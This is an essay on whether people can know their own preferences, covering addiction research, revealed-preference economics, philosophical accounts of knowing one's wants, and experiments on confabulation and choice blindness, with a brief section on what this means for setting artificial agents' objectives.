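# Whether people can know their own preferences, and what that means for setting the objectives of artificial agents

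## What a preference is, and three ways to find one out

Economists, psychologists and moral philosophers all use the idea that people prefer some things to others. Economists use it to explain what people buy and to judge policies, and some philosophers identify a person's well-being with the satisfaction of her preferences, or at least of her considered ones. All of this depends on being able to find out what a person prefers. People can be asked, but they report wants that their choices contradict, and they sometimes misjudge what moves them. Research on how well people know their own preferences includes experiments on introspection, the economic theory of choice and the philosophy of self-deception. It also matters to engineers who have to set an artificial agent's objectives.

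In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues analysed a 2022 national household survey of the United States. Of the 28.8 million adults who smoked, 67.7% said they wanted to quit, and roughly half had tried in the past year. Only 8.8% had recently succeeded, meaning they had stayed off cigarettes for at least six months. If one of these smokers says she wants to quit but buys a pack every morning, what does she want?

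The answer depends on the difference between a preference and a want, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A *preference* is an agent's ranking of one option over another, whether or not the agent is conscious of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls this a "subjective comparative evaluation", subjective because the ranking belongs to someone and comparative because it involves two items. A *want* requires no comparison. It is a state that moves an agent towards something, whether or not she approves of it or would enjoy it.

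The two also differ in their logic. Strict preference is asymmetric, so an agent who ranks A above B does not also rank B above A (A ≻ B → ¬(B ≻ A)). Wants don't follow this rule. The smoker can want a cigarette and want to be rid of cigarettes at the same time without contradicting herself, but she cannot strictly prefer quitting to smoking and smoking to quitting. Some of the apparent conflict may arise because the survey and the morning's purchase involve different options. The survey asks about giving up for good, while the purchase settles only whether she has a pack today. She could rank a life without cigarettes above a life with them, and still rank having today's pack above going without it. These rankings conflict only once she sees that her life is made up of such days.

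### Wanting, liking and approving

A person can want something, like it (enjoy it when she gets it) and approve of it (endorse her want for it when she reflects). The three usually occur together, so people often use one word for all of them. The best evidence that they can occur separately comes from research on addiction. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but when experimenters infused a sweet solution into their mouths, they showed the normal facial signs of pleasure, such as licking their lips. Stimulating the dopamine systems made rats pursue food harder, but they showed no more enjoyment of it.

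Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on this split. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-reactive to drug cues, so the pull towards the drug grows while the pleasure stays level or declines. The pull can last for months or years after the person stops, often alongside a sincere desire to quit. Robinson and Berridge call this pull "wanting", in quotation marks, because it need not involve a conscious goal, as *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains. The definition of a want given above covers both this pull and conscious desires.

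Wanting, liking and approving can each occur with little or none of the other two. An addict who hates his habit and no longer gets much pleasure from the drug wants it without liking or approving of it. Some patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, show liking without wanting, since they rate the taste of a milkshake as highly as anyone but feel no urge to seek one out. A reader's comment on the blog post *Approving reinforces low-effort behaviors* gives an example of approving alone, a person who approves of learning Swahili but never studies because approval is too weak a motive to outweigh the effort.

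It is less clear how common such splits are. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, treats them as exceptions that appear mostly when drugs or disease disturb the dopamine system; ordinarily, people want things in proportion to how rewarding they are. In *The imbalance of self-reported wanting and liking is associated with the degree*, File, Petro and colleagues (2024) asked 123 current smokers to imagine holding a cigarette at the right time and place. The smokers rated how good they would feel before, during and after smoking it, and how much willpower they would need to resist. The gap between willpower needed (the measure of wanting) and pleasure expected (the measure of liking) was larger in more dependent smokers, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The cigarettes were imagined and most of the smokers were only lightly dependent, so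 the study is limited evidence about heavy addiction.

The blogger Yvain draws a more radical conclusion from everyday cases, such as the gambler who hates every second at the slot machine but stays in case he wins the jackpot, or the filmgoer who craves popcorn in a cinema but never in a car dealership. He argues that talk of preferences oversimplifies such cases to the point of being useless. The popcorn case doesn't support this, because popcorn at a film and popcorn at a car dealership are different options, and a person may consistently rank them differently. The gambler is a harder case, because his wanting and his liking give opposite rankings of the same option, and someone has to decide which ranking counts as his preference.

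An *endorsed preference* is one that the person stands by after reflection. Philosophers sometimes idealise this reflection. Richard Arneson's "ideally considered" preferences are those a person would have after thorough deliberation, fully informed, calm and free of errors in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has an easy way to work out what those would be. People disagree about whether endorsed preferences should always override other preferences.

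### Three kinds of evidence

To find out what someone prefers, an observer can listen to what they say, watch what they choose, or learn how they feel afterwards. None of these is the preference itself, and each is evidence of it only under an assumption.

A *stated preference* is what a person says she prefers. It is evidence if she knows what she prefers and is willing to say so, and experiments on false reports cast doubt on both conditions. People can state preferences even between things they cannot choose between, such as winning one lottery prize rather than another. They can also state them at any time. An economist can ask a diner at four in the afternoon how many courses she means to eat that night, whereas the restaurant bill records only what she wanted when the dessert tray arrived.

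Choices are evidence of a preference if the person knew of the alternatives, had true beliefs about them and picked the one she ranked highest. Circumstances can make a choice poor evidence even when she makes no mistake. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford retells the writer Tom Slee's story of a man at the bottom of a remote well whose friend offers to throw him a rope for a million dollars. The man pays, which shows that he prefers ruin to death but not that he would rather have had the rope for nothing.

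People also sometimes make no choice at all. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) reports on four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined after six months. When they were enrolled automatically and could opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. It is hard to believe that changing the default changed employees' preferences between saving and spending that much. Besides passivity, Beshears and colleagues list other reasons to doubt that a choice matches the chooser's interests: complexity, lack of experience, marketing, and costs and benefits that fall at different times.

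How a person feels after a choice is evidence of her preference if she chose for the sake of how she would feel and the feeling comes from what she chose. Such feelings often correct a mistaken choice. New credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each fee a customer pays cuts her chance of paying it again the next month by a third. Beshears and colleagues infer, plausibly, that the early fees were mistakes and that the later behaviour is the better guide. But a worker saves for retirement only once, so she can't learn from a mistake in time to correct it. Many preferences also don't aim at a feeling. A mother who wants her children to do well after her death will feel nothing when they do. People can also be content under oppression, so contentment is a doubtful sign that they have what they would prefer. In practice, most evidence about feelings comes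 from what people say, so it has some of the same weaknesses as what they say about their preferences.

### Revealed preference

Economists did not always start from choices. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* recounts that the founders of modern consumer theory in the 1870s explained demand by utility, which they understood as felt pleasure and pain. Nobody could measure this pleasure and pain reliably, so the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that economists should make do with rankings of better and worse, and by the middle of the twentieth century most did.

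Economists had stopped claiming to know by introspection how utility behaves, but their new theory still relied on a ranking inside the buyer's head. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson raised the old complaint against the new theory in the journal *Economica*. He questioned how economists could claim to know how readily a buyer would trade one good for another. He proposed to start again and define preference by choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

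Ten years later Samuelson described the method, which compares what different baskets of goods cost at different prices. Suppose bread costs $2 a loaf and wine $4 a bottle, and a shopper spends $12 on two loaves and two bottles. She could have bought four loaves and one bottle for the same money, so her purchase reveals a preference for the basket she chose. In general, if she buys basket *x* at prices *p*, she reveals a preference for *x* over every other basket *y* that cost no more (*p·y* ≤ *p·x*).

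The theory also requires her choices to be consistent. Under its central condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, she must not buy the second basket on another day when she could have afforded the first. If wine falls to $2 and she spends $10 on four loaves and one bottle, she breaks the axiom, because the first basket, two loaves and two bottles, would have cost her only $8. Samuelson himself added that the buyer reveals a pattern only if he has a consistent one.

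The axiom doesn't concern motives. The woman who buys cigarettes every morning satisfies it, so according to the theory she prefers cigarettes to anything else she could have bought with the money. Sensible people can also break the axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home. On the next visit, the friend offers her tea or cocaine, and she leaves at once. She could have stayed for tea or gone home both times, but she chose differently because she learned something about her friend from the offer of cocaine.

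A *revealed preference* is the preference that would explain a person's choices if she chose well by her own standards. Beshears and colleagues define it in almost the same way and contrast it with "normative" preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Economists usually assume that the two are the same.

They trusted choices over words because anyone can observe a purchase, and a purchase has consequences for the buyer, whereas talk has few for the speaker. Stafford gives the example of a man who talks at length about classical music but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year, and most people would treat the listening record as the better evidence of his taste.

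Beshears and colleagues accept that self-reports need discounting, but they object to discarding them. People sometimes say things to impress others, but they also buy things for that reason. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little, and a third of those undersavers planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Given how defaults affect enrolment, inertia explains this at least as well as the strict revealed-preference conclusion that the employees were content with their savings all along. We would miss that explanation if we looked only at the employees' choices and not at the survey.

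Most economists kept the mental ranking that Samuelson wanted to abolish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prevailing view in economics today treats preferences as psychological and ordinal. Some economists still hold that preferences merely summarise patterns of choice. Their critics reply that choices also depend on beliefs. A student picks a degree based on what she thinks it will lead to, so an observer who misjudges her beliefs will misjudge her preferences too.

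### Four situations that look alike from outside

An observer who sees the smoker say one thing and do another cannot yet tell why. She may know that she means to go on smoking but tell the interviewer otherwise because it is the respectable answer. In that case, what she wants is hidden from others but not from her, and an anonymous questionnaire might reveal it. VanFrank and colleagues warn that their survey may suffer from this kind of social desirability bias.

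Privacy would not help if she had a *hidden want*, one that an agent acts on but does not acknowledge to itself. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for saline. The dose was too weak to produce any feeling they could report, and they insisted that both buttons gave placebo and that they were trying the two equally, but they kept choosing the cocaine. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a low dose of morphine that they called placebo, though they would not work for real placebo. The cocaine users were wrong about what they had done as well as about what they wanted, so part of their error may have been miscounting. Neither study suggests that anyone had a motive for not knowing, so neither shows *self-deception*, which means holding a false belief because of a motive for holding it.

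A person may also not have formed a preference yet. A smoker who has never thought about quitting will still answer a survey question about it, and her "yes" may be the first view she has held on the matter. Philosophers distinguish incomplete preferences that have one resolution, which the person can discover by reflection or observation, from those that could be resolved in several ways, where what she will end up preferring is undetermined. Some comparisons may never be resolved. For example, a person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. If the smoker's answer changes with the wording of the question, her preference is more likely unformed than hidden.

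Finally, she may have two conflicting wants and know about both. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described such a person, the unwilling addict, who can say that "a force other than his own" moves him to take the drug (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). Frankfurt contrasts him with the "wanton", who may have the same conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts on. If asked, the unwilling addict will openly describe both desires. Many smokers who say they want to quit are probably in this position, since about half of all smokers had tried to quit within the year, which is a lot of effort to make just for appearances. The four situations can also overlap, as when someone admits to a conflict but understates the desire she is ashamed of.

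### Objectives for artificial agents

A developer setting an objective for an artificial agent can likewise ask people what they want it to do, infer this from their choices, or measure how satisfied they are with the results, and each method still depends on its own assumption. A shopping agent that learned from the smoker's purchases would keep buying cigarettes, while one that followed what she said would stop. *Human wanting* (tsvibt, 2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that human wants are provisional, ambiguous and often inexplicit, and that an artificial agent must therefore remain open to human correction in every part. That is a reasonable safeguard when a preference has yet to form, because the person can correct the agent once she has made up her mind. It helps less when she has a want she is unaware of, since she may correct the agent in good faith and steer it away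 from what she wants.

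## How a person comes to know what she wants

A person who says she wants tea doesn't seem to have learned this from evidence, such as the sight of her hand moving towards the kettle, and nobody asks her for any. A colleague needs evidence to say that she wants tea, and he may be wrong. Philosophers have tried to explain this difference by describing how a person answers the question "Do I want this?" Each procedure they describe can lead to a different kind of mistake.

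### Privileged access

Gilbert Ryle coined the phrase "privileged access" in 1949 for a view he meant to attack, that a mind is constantly aware of everything going on in it and cannot be wrong about any of it. In *Knowing What I Want*, Alex Byrne rejects both claims as too strong. His counterexample to constant awareness is Pam, an office worker who has a new colleague's name on the tip of her tongue. She must believe that he is called Andy, since the name comes back to her on the train home, but until then she can't tell that she believes it.

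Byrne keeps two weaker claims. A person has *privileged access* to her states of mind if her beliefs about them, reached in the usual way, are more likely to be knowledge than her beliefs about other people's. She has *peculiar access* if she can learn about them in a way that works only for her own. People can have one without the other. For example, someone may have her own way of telling that she is anxious or depressed but be no better at telling than her friends are.

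Byrne thinks people have both kinds of access to their wants, though he grants that the privilege may be weaker than it is for beliefs. A man who says he wants tea earns his authority by drinking it and looking satisfied. If he says he wants to run the company, or to stay single forever, his friends could reasonably doubt him. People's access may therefore be poorest for the large ambitions they most need to get right.

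### Looking at the option

Byrne models his procedure for finding out what one wants on a procedure for finding out what one believes. Gareth Evans observed that someone wondering whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about the war, not about her own mind. Byrne turns this into a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. Although many things are true that she doesn't believe, the rule won't mislead her about her beliefs, because she can apply it only to what she already takes to be true.

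For wants, Byrne first tries the rule "If φ-ing is the best option, believe that you want to φ", where φ stands for any action. Suppose a friend offers a diner the choice of a sushi bar across town or an Indian restaurant across the street. She thinks about the food, the décor and the taxi ride, decides that the Indian restaurant is best, and says she wants to go there. She may want the sushi too, however, and the rule would miss that. It would also credit her with a want she lacks if the friend were a bore whom she dared not offend, since going would then be best but she would not want to go. Byrne therefore replaces "best" with "desirable", in the dictionary sense of pleasant, choice or excellent:

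> If φ-ing is a desirable option, believe that you want to φ.

Byrne adds a companion rule for undesirable options, by which a person should believe that she does not want them. He uses "want" more narrowly than the earlier definition, which also counts whatever gets the diner to the tedious dinner as a want. He suggests that an intention could get her there without any desire.

One worry is that a person calls an option desirable only because she already knows she wants it, in which case she learns nothing by following the rule. Byrne replies that people rarely count their own wants among the reasons for doing something. For example, a philosopher deciding whether to join a discussion in the lounge wonders whether the others will applaud him or catch him in a fallacy, not whether he wants to join. Roche (2023) defends Byrne's approach in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, adding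 that a person's tastes can shape her judgment of an option without her thinking about those tastes.

The rule for wants is less safe than the rule for beliefs, because it works only as far as people want what they judge desirable. Byrne holds that they mostly do. Roche suggests that this is because the same interests contribute to both the want and the judgment. For example, his interest in personal identity makes him want to watch the television series *Severance* and think it worth watching. He admits that this argument is not definitive. Where want and judgment differ, a person following the rules will claim wants she merely thinks she has reason to have, and deny wants she disapproves of.

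Byrne raises the case of someone who sees that a thing is desirable but does not want it. He imagines lying miserably on the sofa, knowing that a bike ride by the river would cheer him up, but not wanting to go. He doesn't wrongly conclude that he wants to go, so something must stop him from applying the rule. Byrne explains that he knows he intends to stay on the sofa, knows he can't do both, and thinks staying is neither desirable nor better overall than cycling. He can infer from this that he doesn't want to go, because if he did, nothing would be keeping him on the sofa.

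Lauren Ashwell (2012), in *Deep, dark…or transparent?*, objects that this covers too few cases. Staying on a comfortable sofa may be desirable too, and she may still know that she doesn't want to exercise. Or she may judge that having children in a loving home would be valuable, feel no desire to have any, and think well of the childless life she intends to lead. Ashwell also objects that Byrne has the order wrong. If the person sees nothing desirable about staying on the sofa, her only reason for staying is that she doesn't want to exercise, so she must know what she wants before she knows what she intends. This objection is more damaging because Byrne could not meet it by adding more exceptions to his rule.

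Roche reports Byrne's later reply that one bad feature of cycling, such as how tiring it is, can outweigh all the good ones, so the person on the sofa would not really judge the ride desirable. Roche notes that this doesn't help if she does judge it desirable, all things considered. For that case he allows that she may infer her lack of desire from evidence about herself, such as that she is still lying there.

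He says something similar about people who want what they judge worthless. His example is Sinclair, a smoker who has decided that he urgently needs to quit. As his break approaches, Sinclair keeps checking his watch and glancing at a co-worker's purse that he knows contains cigarettes. He pictures cigarettes, and the words "I need a cigarette" run through his head. By Byrne's rules he should conclude that he doesn't want one. Roche suggests that he may have only an urge, not a desire. That hardly helps if "want" is used in its broader sense, which covers urges too. Roche's other reply is that Sinclair can set the rule aside and go by the evidence. This is plausible, but then in both difficult cases a person learns what she wants by some means other than Byrne's.

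### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran also thinks that a person looks to the world to find out what she wants. But he thinks that she forms the want, or takes it up afresh, by concluding that something is worth wanting, whereas Byrne treats her judgment as a sign of the want. Krista Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, illustrates Moran's view with someone who wonders whether she fears unemployment. This person asks instead whether unemployment is to be feared, weighs the reasons, and knows her attitude because she has just settled it. To find out whether she wants something, she asks whether it is to be desired.

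Moran accepts that people learn of some wants in other ways. A patient might take her therapist's word that she wants revenge. But if she sees no reason for revenge, the want is alien to her, and Moran says that information of this kind "may as well be about some other person". He treats hunger and similar bodily desires separately, as feelings that simply come over people. On his account, people who don't know what they want usually haven't made up their minds. A person's motivation can also fail to follow her conclusion, as when she decides that a new job is worth wanting but never feels drawn to it.

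Moran's procedure gives the wrong answer for someone who sees value in a thing but doesn't want it. When her alarm rings, Ashwell judges that she should get up, but she knows she doesn't want to. If she knew her wants by deliberating, she would conclude that she wanted to get up. She also describes the opposite case, wanting to watch another episode of a generic crime drama when she ought to be working. Moran would call her estranged from this desire. Ashwell replies that it doesn't feel like anyone else's. She feels guilty about it, and she would have no reason to unless she took it to be her own.

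Moran has conceded part of this. In a reply to critics quoted in Webber's *Knowing One's Own Desires* (2016), he describes wanting something "because it is both trivial and disgusting" and still acknowledging the want as his own. He allows that what he says about belief needs "substantial modifications" to fit such a case, but according to Webber he doesn't say what they are. Webber doubts they would help. If "desirable" means good, a person can't reliably learn what she wants by judging what is desirable, because people's wants too often differ from their judgments of what is good. If it means attractive to the person herself, she has to weigh the option against her existing desires, so she must already have some way of knowing them.

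Lawlor objects that Moran treats two questions as one: what a person wants and what to want. A woman can conclude that she wants something but shouldn't pursue it. Moran could answer that he is concerned with a person's taking responsibility for her wants, which she can't do just by gathering evidence about them. That may be right, but it leaves open whether she had the want before she started deliberating.

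### Noticing what appeals

Ashwell proposes a repair in which a person finds out whether she wants something by considering it and noticing whether it appeals to her, rather than judging whether it is good. Ashwell suggests that an option can look good to someone who judges it bad, or fail to look good to someone who judges it good, just as the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

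Ashwell's account handles both test cases. In the first, a person believes her dentist that flossing is desirable, but flossing doesn't appeal to her, so she doesn't report wanting to floss. In the second, another glass of wine looks attractive to her even though she has good evidence that it would be a mistake, so she reports wanting it. But Ashwell must now suppose that people have a capacity for seeing value in things, and probably that their wants cause them to see it. Byrne's approach attracted philosophers largely because it didn't require a special capacity of this kind.

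In an earlier conference paper, *Knowing Our Desires*, Ashwell raised two doubts about the idea that a person can tell what she wants from how attractive things look to her. The first draws on research that separates wanting from liking. How attractive a thing looks may be a better guide to whether a person likes it than to whether she feels moved to get it, so someone using this method could mistake a liking for a want. The second is that children recognise by about two and a half that different people want different things, but seldom contrast their own beliefs with other people's until after three. If their wants appeared to them simply as good qualities in objects, one would expect them to assume that everyone wanted the same objects. Ashwell concluded at the time that a person has to pay some attention to herself to know what she wants. Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire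 as Motivation*, argues more broadly that the accounts given by Moran, Byrne and Ashwell all fail, either because they don't explain a person's authority about her desires or because they don't really have her look outward.

### Tracing thoughts to their causes

Lawlor tells people to look inward. She grants that some wants are easy to know, such as wanting to be over the flu. But a person may not know whether she wants her mother-in-law to live with her, or whether she wants to stay in her line of work, yet still feel that there is an answer to find. Lawlor calls this kind of self-knowledge a "cognitive accomplishment" because the search for an answer takes effort and can fail.

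Her main example is Katherine, who is watching her small son sleep when she hears the words "Have another" in her head. She can't tell whether this is an instruction, a question or the answer to a question, but she starts to notice her own reactions. As she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms. When an acquaintance announces a pregnancy, Katherine feels something that could be envy.

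She tries out a conclusion, "I think I want another child." If it puts her at ease, she may stop there. More likely she resists it, and begins to call up the scenes deliberately and examine them more closely. She may notice that the child she imagines is always just like the one she has, and that she daydreams about freezing him in time. That would suggest she wants to have this child all over again. Or she may enjoy imagining even the crying and the night feeds, which would fit wanting a new baby. She can also act on the conclusion provisionally, for instance by keeping the old baby clothes.

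Lawlor gives two signs that a person has correctly identified what she wants. The want should explain why these images keep coming, and naming it should change what she feels and thinks next. Katherine, for example, begins to feel hope or anticipation, and she asks how they might manage another child instead of whether she wants one. Neither sign is conclusive, and Lawlor warns that some people cling to the first answer they reach because they can't bear not knowing.

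Katherine is asking what causes her to keep thinking about babies, not what would make it reasonable to think about them. Lawlor speculates that wants produce such images because gripping images capture attention, and people are more likely to satisfy a want they are attending to.

Neither test case causes difficulty, because Katherine never has to ask whether a second child would be good. She could judge that it would be good for the family and find no sign in her thoughts that she wants it. Sinclair could trace his images of cigarettes to a want that he thinks worthless. The main risk is naming the wrong cause, for example by mistaking nostalgia for her son's infancy, or pressure from relatives, for a desire for another baby. A critic may also say that Katherine had no desire either way until she named one. Byrne accepts that this sometimes happens. In his example, a diner forms a desire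 for Indian food only when her friend asks.

Many philosophers reply that people know their wants without inferring them from anything. Lawlor answers that such inferences can be too quick to notice. She adds that once a person has named her want, the images she used as evidence for it seem to be part of it, and she forgets that she used them that way. If so, the feeling of knowing a want directly is not evidence against Lawlor's view, but it is also hard to show from experience alone that an inference took place.

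### Interpreting oneself like anyone else

Lawlor thinks that inference is only one of many ways people come to know their wants. Peter Carruthers gives inference a much larger role. Roche counts him among the philosophers who hold that people know their own minds by "mindreading", the same ability they use to work out what others think and want. Carruthers allows that when a person applies this ability to herself, it can draw on her sensations and mental images without having to interpret them. But he thinks she has to work out her wants by considering what she has done, what situation she is in and what has been going through her head, and settling on the want that makes best sense of it all.

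On this view, a person has little privileged access to her own wants. She has some evidence that nobody else has, such as her mental images, but no special method for inferring what she wants from it. When she knows her wants better than her friends do, it is because she has more evidence. She can also make any mistake about herself that she could make about a friend, including believing a flattering or conventional story that happens to fit the evidence.

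Carruthers can easily explain both test cases because he treats a person's opinion of an option as only one of many clues to what she wants. The woman on the sofa sees that the sun is out, her bicycle is ready and she hasn't moved, and concludes that she doesn't want to ride. Sinclair can conclude from the watch, the purse and the images that he wants a cigarette.

Carruthers's view that people learn what they want by interpreting themselves is harder to defend when the want is easy to know. Byrne points out that a man sitting quietly in his cubicle can know that he wants tea with no behaviour to go on. Carruthers can reply that the man infers this, quickly and without noticing, from a passing image of a cup or a thought in words. The dispute is therefore about how much self-knowledge comes from interpretation. Alvin Goldman, who believes that people have an inner sense for their own states,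 agrees that they sometimes interpret themselves as they interpret others. According to Roche, he has to agree, because people sometimes sincerely give false accounts of their own minds. Carruthers would expect such errors, but they don't show that people interpret themselves when they are right.

### Where a want could stay hidden

The accounts differ most over hidden wants. Someone who follows Byrne's rules will fail to notice a want whenever it conflicts with her opinion of the thing she wants. If she thinks the thing is undesirable, the companion rule will lead her to sincerely deny wanting it. If Byrne is right, hidden wants should tend to be for things people disapprove of or see no point in. The cocaine users with the two buttons would fit this, since they saw nothing good about the button they favoured.

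According to Moran, more deliberation would not uncover a want that a person doesn't know she has. It would give her a new resolution, which she might hold sincerely while still acting on the old want. She could learn of the old want from a therapist or from her own conduct, but she would know it only as a fact about herself until she could see a reason to have it.

If Ashwell is right, a person should usually be able to notice a want because it makes its object look attractive to her, even if she insists that the object is worthless. The wants most likely to stay hidden would be those that motivate her without making their objects more attractive, as may happen in addiction.

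Lawlor limits her claims to wants that nothing systematically keeps from awareness, though she thinks it uncontroversial that people can learn of unconscious wants only by inference. Her method suggests that a person could look for evidence of an unconscious want in images that keep returning after she has offered an explanation for them. The method would fail if the want produced no images, or if the person had a motive for misreading them.

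On Carruthers's view, every want is hidden from a person until she correctly interprets the evidence for it. A want can stay hidden without any special barrier, because she may have too little evidence or prefer another interpretation. A friend who has watched her for years could therefore sometimes know what she wants before she does, and he could be right even when she sincerely contradicts him.

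## How accurate people's reports of their wants and motives are

However people find out what they want, psychologists can test how often they are right. The evidence they compare a report with depends on what the person is reporting. A diner may be right that she prefers the fish, but wrong that she ordered it for her health and wrong about how much she will enjoy it. Researchers can test her stated preference by watching what she picks. They can test her reason by changing one feature of the situation for half of a large group, seeing whether the choices change, and asking people whether that feature influenced them. They can test her prediction by asking her after dinner how much she enjoyed the fish.

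### Giving reasons for a choice

The best-known tests of how accurately people report their reasons are in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one consumer survey, 52 passersby said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for their reasons. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Another 378 people compared four different nightgowns, and they too favoured the one on the right.

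In another experiment, people got cause and effect backwards. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group denied that disliking the teacher had affected their view of his accent. They said his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

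People also named causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a selection from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out changed how moving the students found the scene by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have increased the impact for them too.

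That prediction is good support for Nisbett and Wilson's explanation of such errors. They argue that a person asked for her reasons picks a cause that seems likely to produce a response like hers, as an onlooker would, rather than looking back at how she decided. She will therefore name the real cause if it is noticeable and plausible, but miss it if it is as unlikely as the position of a pair of stockings.

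The experiments have weaknesses, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several of them. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Many of the effects were also partial. In one experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs meant to influence their answers to later questions. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make them answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising them raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. About half of the students who gave the expected answer would therefore have given it anyway, so one who said she chose Tide because her mother used it may have been right.

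Early critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never made clear what they meant by a mental process. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection to the stocking study, arguing that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that a person could introspect only on the process. This is a fair point about introspection, but shoppers who denied that position had influenced them were still wrong. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims went too far.

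### Defending a choice one did not make

Experiments like these can show that many people in a group give false reasons, but they seldom show which people do. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and each of 120 participants pointed to the one they found more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

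Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 switched rounds (13%). Even counting switches they reported in interviews afterwards, they caught no more than 26%. They noticed no more often when the two faces looked less alike, but they did notice more often when they had unlimited time to choose. Johansson and colleagues call this failure "choice blindness".

The reasons participants gave for the switched faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for faces they had really chosen. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say she liked the woman's dark hair. Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation a *confabulation*. Other participants gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the switched photograph, so they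 had kept some trace of their real reasons. Because the two sets of reports were so similar, Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also invent their reasons for ordinary choices. But the similarity doesn't establish this, since true and invented explanations can easily sound alike.

In interviews afterwards, 84% of the participants said they would have noticed if someone had switched the photographs. The psychologist Emily Pronin calls this kind of confidence the *introspection illusion*: people tend to believe they can see directly why they think and act as they do. They trust other people's introspection less, and they tend to ignore their own behaviour when judging themselves, though they rely on behaviour when judging others. A person's certainty about her reasons is therefore weak evidence that she is right about them.

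Researchers have since found choice blindness many times. When experimenters in a supermarket switched the jam or tea that shoppers had just chosen, the shoppers caught no more than a third of the switches. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found it in three experiments with 77, 41 and 442 participants, but also found that it depends on trust in the experimenter. In the first experiment, the computer seemed to crash halfway through, and an actor posing as a researcher either fixed it confidently or admitted that he lacked the skills. On the next switched round, 44% of those who had met the incompetent researcher reported the switch, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no crash. The difference faded later in the session, and even participants with reason to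 distrust the researcher missed more than half of the switches.

Some participants may notice a switch and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) provides good evidence of this. Forty-one people chose between colour photographs on a screen, and the computer switched their choice on eight of thirty rounds. They objected at the time to 56% of the switches. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the switched rounds. Adding these answers raised the share they had caught to 92%. Nine of the ten people who had never objected said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened on switched rounds they had not reported.

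Some choice blindness remains even in this test. When the Tübingen team used black-and-white faces, 23 participants missed about a quarter of the switches both during the experiment and afterwards. They also wrongly picked out more of the ordinary rounds, so some of their correct answers may have been guesses. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews after the original study showed that people had not simply been afraid to speak up. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* describes an online experiment in which researchers told people to look out for false feedback, but people still accepted options they had rejected. The figure of 13% therefore probably understates how often people notice, but some people do sincerely explain choices they never made. Accepting the wrong option can also change people's later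 preferences, which is a different effect from misreporting a reason.

### Saying what one wants in a partner

A person can be wrong about her reasons and still know what she prefers. Research on romantic partners tests whether people know their preferences by comparing the qualities they say they want with the qualities of the people they like. In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited* (2008), Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel asked students about their ideal partners before a speed-dating event. As in earlier surveys, men put more weight on looks than women did, and women put more weight on earning prospects. At the event, looks affected men's and women's interest about equally, and so did earning prospects. Individual students' ideals also did not predict which qualities would attract them.

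A much larger test found people's reports slightly more accurate. For *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (2025), Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how much they wanted each of 35 qualities in a partner, then checked whether they felt more positively about partners who matched this profile. They did, but the association was weak (0.19, where 1 would be perfect). Part of it arose because most people want similar things, such as kindness, and because someone who already likes her partner may rate him well on everything, as the students did with the warm teacher. When the researchers accounted for how well partners matched what people in general want, the association fell to 0.11. For single qualities it averaged only 0.04.

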